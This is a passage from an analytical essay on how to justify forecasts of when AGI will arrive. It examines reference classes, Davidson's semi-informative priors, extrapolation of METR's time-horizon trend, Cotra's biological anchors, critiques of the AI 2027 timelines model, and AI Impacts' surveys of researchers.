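Others dispute premise 3 by arguing that forecasters can do well without an agreed reference class. Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 had no obvious reference class. On 15 December 2021, the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion.

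This is only one example, and defenders of Metaculus had every reason to pick a success. It is also fairly similar to the questions forecasters usually face. Russia had taken Crimea in 2014, satellite images showed its troops gathering, and the forecasters had practised on many other questions about wars and governments. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. To count against them, the example would have to show that people can forecast well when they have neither closely comparable cases nor much evidence about the case itself.

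A third group of replies challenges premise 1. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet no government can avoid forming a view of how likely another is. If officials had to satisfy every reasonable doubter first, they could do very little about any new danger. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay that makes a case similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's, answers that governments can act without a headline probability. They already fund pandemic preparedness that way, and they can fund several approaches at once, choose cheap steps that are easy to reverse, and wait for visible milestones before spending more. That seems right for modest measures, but it's less helpful when the choice is between an expensive measure and doing nothing. An official then has to decide whether the danger is big enough to justify the expense, which involves judging its probability even if she never writes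 down a number.

The essay also argues that nothing could refute a 30% estimate of extinction risk. But the same is true of any single probability, including a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The problem with the extinction estimate is therefore that nobody has a set of similar forecasts to check it against.

### The reference class problem

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that lacking a reference class is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct one. Even a car insurer has to choose whether to class a driver with others in her city, others her age or others with her model of car, and each class has a different accident rate. The choice might change the estimate by a fifth or so, which the insurer can tolerate.

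The choice of past cases matters more for rarer events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so a forecaster wondering whether Greece would leave had no direct precedent. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested several broader classes of cases, including failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, and forced changes of currency. Forecasts based on these classes could easily differ.

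In "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too" (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects people who think a probability is a degree of belief as well as those who think it is a frequency. Someone who treats her probability as a degree of belief usually wants it to be reasonable given her evidence, so she must decide which similarities to past events are relevant. She can avoid that decision by asking only that her beliefs be consistent with one another, but then other people have no reason to be guided by them. Cosmos Institute applies the problem to AI. It says extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and that there is no principled way to choose between these classes.

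People who forecast AGI have used at least three sorts of comparison. One is with ambitious research programmes, in which a scientific field spends decades trying to build something its members think is possible. This comparison is apt because AI researchers are doing the same. But people remember the programmes that worked, and anyone who lists powered flight and the atomic bomb and forgets the projects that failed will conclude that ambitious research nearly always succeeds.

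AGI can also be compared with technologies that changed the whole economy, such as steam power and electricity. Very few of these have appeared, and their frequency measures how often any such technology appears. AGI is one particular technology, so its chance of appearing in a given year should be lower than that overall rate.

Sceptics often prefer a third class, past predictions of AGI. Since the 1950s people have repeatedly announced that human-level AI was a couple of decades away, and every prediction whose date has passed has been wrong. But until a technology exists, every expired prediction of it has failed, however close the technology is. In 1902 the record of people predicting powered aeroplanes looked just as bad. The failures are a good reason to distrust the methods those forecasters used, but they add little evidence about AGI itself beyond the fact that decades of work haven't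 produced it.

### Turning a comparison into a probability

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calculated what forecast that fact and a few comparisons can support. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field of AI, and who learns each year only how much effort has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. He then asked what probability of AGI would be reasonable for this person.

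He started with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which treats each year as a trial that might succeed. Before any trials, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is the share of successes in the record, or 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, from 1956 to the start of 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and 20% by the end of 2036.

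Laplace's rule is far too optimistic at the beginning. It would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew that ambitious research usually takes a long time could have made a better forecast. Davidson gives the example of someone who guesses that a month-old building will stand for another month, based only on its age and not on how long buildings normally last.

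Davidson's fix is to add more imaginary failures to the starting record. If AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year, the record starts with one success and 299 failures. If the first-year chance is p and AGI has not arrived after n years, the chance that it arrives in the next year is 1/(1/p + n).

By 2026 there had been about 70 failed years. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/370, so the chance of another failure is 369/370. If that year fails, the chance of failure in the following one is 370/371, and so on, up to 378/379 in the tenth year. When these ten fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels and leaves 369/379, or 97.4%. The chance of AGI within the ten years is the remaining 10/379, about 2.6%. For any p, and any number m of future years, the chance of success is

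m / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

The same formula, with n set to zero, converts a comparison with past cases into a value of p. Davidson listed eleven successful cases of ambitious research, which took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he conservatively estimated that such a programme has a 25% chance of succeeding within 100 years. A p of 1/300 matches that estimate, because the formula then gives 100/399, or almost exactly 25%. A more optimistic reader might expect a 50% chance within 50 years, which requires a p of about 1/50.

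His other comparisons included notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He derived an upper limit of 1/130 from the history of technologies that transformed work and society. He also checked what his method would predict for other transformative technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020. Values of p above about 1/100 seemed to predict too many breakthroughs per decade, though he put little trust in the exact limit. The table shows what several of his values give for the ten years from 2026.

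| Comparison | p | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research programmes, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% |
| Ambitious research programmes, conservative reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Bottom of Davidson's preferred range | 1/1000 | 0.9% |
| Ambitious research programmes, lower limit | 1/3000 | 0.3% |

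### How much depends on the choice

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model, warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result. Ambitious research programmes appear three times in the table, and their highest result is more than twenty times the lowest. Two people could therefore agree that AGI belongs in that class and still disagree this much about how often such programmes succeed. Davidson thought this class the most relevant of the four. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least relevant, because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI. He described all his arguments for particular values of p as fairly weak.

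Davidson also had to choose what counts as a trial. If each year is a trial, 1960, when few people worked on AI, counts as much as 2020. If each 1% increase in total research effort is a trial instead, the field's recent growth produces many more trials per year, and his central estimate of the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system is a trial, the estimate is 15%. He weighted the three methods equally, assigned an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

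One commenter on the LessWrong version of the guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, thought the approach was useless because AI research never had a clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson's method partly avoids this objection. He estimates p from how often research succeeds over decades, so nobody has to imagine what might have happened at Dartmouth in 1956. He also argues that readers can drop the idea of trials and treat the result as a probability distribution over how long AGI will take.

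Davidson's assumption that the chance of success, p, is the same in every trial is harder to defend. If AGI requires several steps in order, it had almost no chance in the early years and a better one later. Davidson tested a model of this kind and found that after a few decades its yearly chances were within a factor of two of those in his constant-chance model. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about p.

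The method's main weakness is that it is untested. Davidson wanted to collect technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century and check whether his approach would have given them sensible probabilities, but he left this for future research. A reliabilist, who judges a belief by how often the process behind it succeeds, would want to see the results before trusting even the 1–18% range. An evidentialist could accept the range sooner, as a fair description of how little the evidence the method admits can show.

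### Why current AI should change the answer

With p set to 1/300 and each year counted as a trial, the model gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 when Davidson ran it from 2020. Run from 2026, it gives 2.6%. The start date and deadline are the same, so the calculation divides the years remaining by 379 in both cases, and only the years remaining have changed, from 16 to 10. The estimate would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress since 2020 or if researchers had nearly reached AGI. Davidson's combined estimate drops similarly, from 8% to 4.6%, if we assume that AGI hasn't arrived by 2025.

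Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI systems because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He notes that nobody should use his method to predict the next iPhone's release if Apple has already announced the date. When there is good evidence about the particular case, forecasters should rely mostly on that evidence instead of the reference class.

In 2021 that evidence mostly pointed to a lower chance in the near term. Davidson thought AI was nowhere near matching people at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research, and that this made AGI within a few years less likely than his model implied. Five years later, the evidence on research looks very different, given METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. A person who came out of isolation in 2026 and learned this should not keep their estimate at 2.6%.

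How far they should move depends on how much more likely the evidence is if AGI is close than if it isn't. Getting from 2.6% to even odds by 2036 would take evidence about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from 7.8% would take a factor of 12, and starting from 0.9% a factor of 107. Strong enough evidence would therefore bring people who chose very different reference classes to similar conclusions.

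People also disagree about how strong the evidence is. A sceptic who believes AGI depends on a missing idea might think the speed-up at Anthropic is only two or three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Someone who thinks AI that helps with research will soon do all of the research would give a much higher ratio. No reference class can settle this, because it is a disagreement about how AI works.

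This choice of evidence has affected published timelines. In a review that used forecasts from 2022, Epoch AI found that Davidson's model put the median date for AGI after 2100, while Metaculus put it at 2039 and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, put it at 2043. Their definitions differed, but Epoch AI thought much of the gap came from the human forecasters' attention to recent progress in machine learning, which Davidson had left out.

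### Who has to prove what

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy examined whether "no AGI soon" should be the default view. He was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He didn't find enough to justify the common reaction, which he had shared, that predicting such AI this century is a wild claim that needs extraordinarily good arguments. Epoch AI reports his estimates of the probability of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

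Davidson's formula shows that the most popular defence of the default, that researchers have been trying and failing for seventy years, can support little by itself. Someone who starts with a p of 1/1000 lowers her estimate for the next year only to 1/1070 after 70 failures, so she was almost as doubtful before the research began. Someone who starts at 1/50 falls much further, to 1/120, but still has a 7.8% chance for the coming decade. Failure so far is a good argument against people who are sure that AGI is about to arrive, but it can't bring anyone's estimate for the decade down to 1% unless they started close to that.

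A sceptic might answer that the attempt to build AGI began long before 1956, because people have been trying to automate their work since the first societies. If the trials begin in 5000 BC and every year counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, is only about 0.2%. But weighting the years equally assumes that a year of work in the Bronze Age was as likely to produce AGI as a year now. When Davidson gave less weight to years with fewer people or slower technological progress, the 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only a few hundred, and the chance was between about 1% and 5% for values of p between 1/1000 and 1/100.

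Other people find the claim suspicious because AGI would matter so much. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that anyone who thinks we live at the most influential time in history needs strong evidence, because there have been so many other times and there may be many more. That is a fair demand for a claim about all of history, but it is less relevant to when a technology will arrive. Davidson's upper limit of 1/130 already takes the rarity of transformative technologies into account, and it still allows a nearly 5% chance of AGI in ten years.

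A sceptic who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below 1% needs an argument for it. On this model, her forecast implies a p of about 1/1000, which means that in 1956 she would have thought it reasonable to expect AGI to take about a thousand years. She may be able to defend that, or she may have evidence that current methods won't lead to AGI, but either would be a substantive claim about AI. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2036 also needs strong evidence from current systems, because none of the comparisons in the table gives a probability close to 50%. The easiest of these positions to support from past cases alone is "probably not within ten years", which is a much weaker claim than "almost certainly not".

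Governments must also decide what to do when neither side has proved its case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They argue that high estimates of extinction risk need the closest scrutiny because advocates use them to justify restrictions, and they don't discuss possible underestimates. One reader objected in a comment that uncertain estimates could be too low as well as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it.

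The reader has a point about consistency, but the asymmetry makes sense as a rule about coercion. Courts demand more evidence to convict than to acquit, even though wrongful acquittals also do harm. The rule doesn't, however, make low forecasts true, or safe to rely on for other purposes. If a government cancelled a retraining programme because officials were sure AGI couldn't arrive before 2040, the workers who lost out could reasonably ask for the evidence. A 3% chance of AGI by then might be enough to justify keeping the programme but far too low to justify banning AI research.

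## Extrapolated trends and explicit models as grounds

Many forecasters plot some measure of AI ability against time, see that the points lie near a line, and extend the line. The points alone can't justify this, because countless curves pass near them and then diverge. The forecaster also needs a reason to think that such trends usually continue. Researchers have checked how often they did for older technologies.

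### How well technology trends have held up

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. They tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. One rule was a general version of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another came from Theodore Wright, who suggested in 1936 that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

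Wright's rule, which predicts a technology's cost from cumulative production, forecast best, but Moore's, which predicts it from time, was nearly as good. Production usually grew exponentially, so the two rules gave similar forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that they usually erred in the same direction too, so their agreement gave little extra reason to believe either. AI forecasters who get similar dates from two trends should check for the same problem. For example, revenue and benchmark scores can both rise because companies are spending more on computing.

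The economist William Nordhaus proposed a rule that combined Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The problem was overfitting, since a rule with more adjustable numbers can match accidents in the old data that won't happen again.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They took 66 technologies, kept the 53 that were clearly getting cheaper, and made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

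τ + τ²/m.

The expected squared error of a trend forecast grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated slope, which adds to the forecast's error every year. With m at 5, the sum is 1.2 for one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is the square root, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. Because these are errors in logarithms, a forecast that is typically off by 10% after one year would be off by about 60% after ten, and by a factor of 2.4 after twenty. Real errors were larger than this simple version implies, because good years tended to follow good years, but they grew with the number of years ahead at about the predicted rate.

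These hindcasts give a reliabilist a scored record, which Davidson's method lacked. The record is of the method's accuracy, not any forecaster's, so someone who has never forecast anything can rely on it if her case is similar enough to the 53 technologies.

AI is only partly like the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. They selected those technologies after looking at the whole data set, and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of a trend can't make that selection. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast beyond about eleven years, and technologies that improved faster did so more erratically. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost halving about every ten months. METR's time horizon for AI has doubled in less time than that on all of METR's estimates, so if the two measures are comparable at all, a forecaster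 should expect unusually large errors for AI.

### What METR measures

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A much longer one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast, which takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR recorded how long the successful attempts took. It then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted this curve:

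chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. For each model, the fit finds its horizon h and a number β that sets how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person four hours, not to how long the AI can work unattended, and the AI usually finishes them much sooner.

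The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this growth rate more than any single horizon, because if their tasks were unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long but the growth rate would hardly change.

The forecasters extended the trend line to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, and got a central estimate of mid-2029 with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval covers only measurement noise. It leaves out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

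### From twelve hours to a month

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes about 3.8 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times: 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days per doubling, the increase would take about 11 months, and at 196 days, about two years.

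The table gives the resulting dates for this target and three others. The 80% row assumes a starting horizon of 2.4 hours, because Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long.

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, 50% success | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 167 hours, 50% success | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
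| 167 hours, 80% success | 6.1 | August 2027 | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2,000 hours, 50% success | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

If the true starting horizon was 6 or 24 hours instead of 12, every date moves by one doubling time, which is only three to six months. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is.

Choosing a window also implies a claim about causes. A forecaster who uses 89 days is assuming that something changed in 2024 and will keep having the same effect. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. The post predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets. A forecaster who agrees should start with the 89-day line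 and then bend it towards a slower one, though the points on the graph don't show when the slowdown will begin.

The dates also depend on METR's choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, removed some flawed ones, and remeasured 14 existing models. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, which brings the 167-hour date forward by about two and a half months.

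Many uses of AI require a success rate above 50%. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no marking errors. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results from much harder tasks, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a shorter estimated 80% horizon.

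### Where the measurements run out

METR's data is weakest for long tasks, which matter most to the estimates for the newest models. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people have completed only five under timed conditions, and METR's staff estimated how long the rest would take. If those estimates tend to be too high, recent models have looked better than they are, and some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 isn't real. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025, when the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could have trained on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

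By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at nearly every task in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning it has too few hard tasks left to show how much better a new model is. Small choices in the analysis then have large effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it warned that its newest figures weren't robust.

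The extrapolation is hard to check. Some model should have reached 40 hours in July 2026 on the 89-day line, but not until January 2027 on the 196-day line. A good measurement in the autumn of 2026 would have been strong evidence for one line over the other, but 40 hours is well above the ceiling of what METR can measure.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend lines to estimate when models will reach time horizons of 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. Following METR's rule, it leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. It gives a range for each date by refitting the line to 10,000 random selections of models. But those ranges don't include any error in METR's tasks, so they understate how uncertain the dates are.

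### From test results to real work

Even if the trend continues and a model reaches 167 hours, a forecaster could still be wrong to conclude that the model can do a month of an employee's work.

Human time is a reasonable guide to how hard METR's tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis from October, finds that the two match well overall, with a kink for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. On other tasks, human time can be a poor guide. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning as an example of something easy for people but hard for AI. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when AI had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and AI's success at it, though more expensive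 jobs presumably take longer.

An AI's time horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict, so an AI with a one-hour horizon might save an experienced maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes.

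Gaps like these matter less to a forecast if they stay the same size. If AI's horizon in some kind of work is 50 times shorter than on METR's tasks but grows at the same rate, it is 5.6 doublings behind, which is about 1.4 years at 89 days per doubling or 3 years at 196. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changes during the work. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly as on the others, which is some evidence for equal growth.

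A widening gap would be much worse, and there is a reason to expect one. Companies can train AI on any task that a computer can mark automatically, and nearly all of METR's tasks are of this kind, so AI could improve faster on them than on work that only a person can judge. This would fit Naam's finding that AI completes much shorter tasks in companies' own use. Growth rates differ even between programming tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days on their own tasks over a similar period, though they suspected that errors in the human times explained part of the difference.

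Month-long jobs also differ in kind from METR's tasks. An employee spends much of a month asking colleagues questions, getting feedback and adjusting to changed plans, while METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no conversation. METR says its method provides no right answer to the question of whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need a manager. We can't get that answer from more data on self-contained tasks.

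### Biological anchors

Some forecasters build models of what drives AI progress instead of extending a line. Ajeya Cotra published the most influential early one, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, in 2020. She estimated when a developer would be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI. The calculation has four parts:

1. the computation that training would take with the methods of 2020;
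2. how quickly better algorithms reduce that amount;
3. how quickly computation gets cheaper;
4. how much a developer would be willing to spend.

The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

Nobody knew how much computation would be required, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Three others assumed an AI that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and used results from machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. The sixth based the AI's size on that of the human genome. Cotra weighted the anchors by her own judgement, and her median estimate was around 2050.

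The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 powers of ten. If the affordable amount of computation grew tenfold every four years, it would reach the highest anchor 68 years after the lowest, so Cotra's date depended heavily on the weights she gave the anchors. She had good data on the price of computation but no comparable data on which anchor was right.

In December 2021, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the biological anchors were no guide, because AI and brains use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed out that Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 and arrived at a date of about 2010.

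Karnofsky replied that month that he used Cotra's model to bound the date, not to pinpoint it. This is a good but incomplete answer, because a bound needs weaker assumptions. If repeating evolution would produce intelligence, then 10⁴¹ operations are enough even with a clumsy method, and anyone who expects AGI to arrive long after that much computation becomes affordable needs a reason other than a shortage of computing power. But evolution also needed a world for animals to live in, and simulating one could take much more computation. The lowest anchor doesn't give a firm bound either. An algorithm better than the brain's could need less, and Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train its PaLM model in 2022 without getting anything transformative. Cotra had thought this anchor was probably too low and gave it little weight.

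Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens the 2050 median more than it weakens Karnofsky's use of the model. The model was a poor reason to forecast 2050 rather than 2035, but it was a reason to take AGI this century seriously in 2020, when many people thought computers were nowhere near powerful enough.

### The *AI 2027* timelines model

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model in 2025 alongside its *AI 2027* story. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used it to estimate when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does their researchers' programming much faster and more cheaply than the researchers can. The simpler of its two methods started with METR's horizon at 80% success, which was then 15 minutes, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland set the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at ten years of work, and Jurkovic set it at a month and a half.

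They gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the accelerating curve, D doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ᴰ) / 0.1 months.

As D grows, 0.9ᴰ shrinks towards zero, so the doublings take no more than 45 months in total, however many there are, and the horizon is infinite at 45 months.

The accelerating curve makes the forecast oddly insensitive to the data. If a work-year is 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's target is 10 doublings away and Lifland's is 16.3. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, Lifland's target takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's. On the accelerating curve it takes less than 8 months longer, although the target horizon is 80 times as long. A physicist who went through the code in 2025 pointed out that even a starting horizon of a few nanoseconds would hardly matter on this curve.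 Someone else then ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the other curves depend on the starting point.

Lifland and Jurkovic argued for acceleration on the grounds that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one day to two, and that progress had been faster since 2024. The physicist replied that these arguments at best supported some acceleration, not this particular curve. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched it about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later re-analysis, supports his point with its own fits.

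He also ran the model backwards. Its extra speed-up from AI helping with research implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was only 3–30%. With this effect included, the typical accelerating curve missed the historical horizons badly. The forecasters hadn't checked their model against the past in this way before publishing.

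The other method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, began by estimating when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. In their write-up, a curve fitted to past scores put this date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation used ranges that the forecasters had typed in instead of the curve's result, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He said the curve had informed his range, but a reader could easily have thought the benchmark data determined the forecast.

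Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that any forecast covering all the important factors has to include some guesses, and that readers can at least see the guesses in a model. They also asked what better model their critics would use. An update that year replaced the fixed 10% figure with a range and delayed Lifland's modelled dates by about two years.

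The group's later model has an explicit setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. METR notes that changing this setting alone can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its true value. The problem with the accelerating curve therefore remains, but readers can now see the setting and try other values.

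### When a model adds evidence

A model's date is only as well supported as the inputs that determine it. Varying each input within a reasonable range shows which ones move the date most. In the accelerating version of the 2025 model, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, but changing the 10% figure to 5% makes that 90 months, and changing it to 20% makes it 22.5. Nobody had measured the 10% figure, so the date depended mostly on a guess. Running thousands of simulations doesn't fix this, because each one draws its numbers from ranges that the forecasters chose.

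The price of computation in Cotra's model is different because she could look it up, and it might not have supported her conclusion. A model adds evidence when inputs like this substantially affect its forecast, or when its structure has forecast well in cases its author didn't use to build it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test influential models of AI progress in both ways, as they already do with climate models. Outsiders are more likely than the author to try input values that would weaken the author's conclusion.

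A model made mostly of guesses can still be useful. It can show that a forecaster's beliefs are inconsistent, as running the 2025 model backwards did for Jurkovic, and which unknown is most worth measuring. If it gives definite probabilities, later results can also count against it, as METR's November estimate of the pace at Anthropic did against the AI Futures Project's August model.

For forecasts a year or two ahead, the hindcasts favour a simple trend line with wide error bars, fitted over more than one time window. But a simple line doesn't account for AI speeding up AI research, which may already be happening. A forecaster who includes this effect has to guess its size, and should show the forecast dates with and without it.

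To forecast a date for AGI, the forecaster also has to decide what horizon AGI corresponds to. Lifland and Jurkovic worked on the same model with the same data but chose targets that differed by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the date by about a year and a half if the horizon doubles steadily every 89 days, and by almost three and a half years if it doubles every 196 days. Better measurements of the trend would not resolve their disagreement about the target.

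## Expert, crowd and market opinion as evidence

Most people who have a date in mind for AGI took it from a survey of researchers, a well-known forecaster, a company executive or a friend who follows the subject, rather than working it out themselves. People rely on others in the same way for most of what they know about medicine and engineering. But a date accepted this way is justified only to the extent that there are good reasons to trust its source.

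A source deserves trust if it has relevant evidence that the reader lacks and has shown that it can turn such evidence into accurate answers. A weather forecaster meets both requirements, because she has satellite data and finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Forecasters of AGI get no such feedback, and a reader may not be able to tell from their results on shorter-term questions whose date to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on a set of questions about 2025.

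When several sources agree, it also matters how they came to agree. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would repeat his claim whether or not it was true, so a thousand followers give a listener no more reason to believe it than the guru alone does. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if she might have disagreed with him when he was wrong.

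### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known expert opinion on AGI comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone uses it. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

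*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first, from 2016. AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the fourth survey's main figures. The last column of the table covers a second question, about the "full automation of labor".

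| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The researchers in the newest row answered in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect any AI developments from 2025 or 2026.

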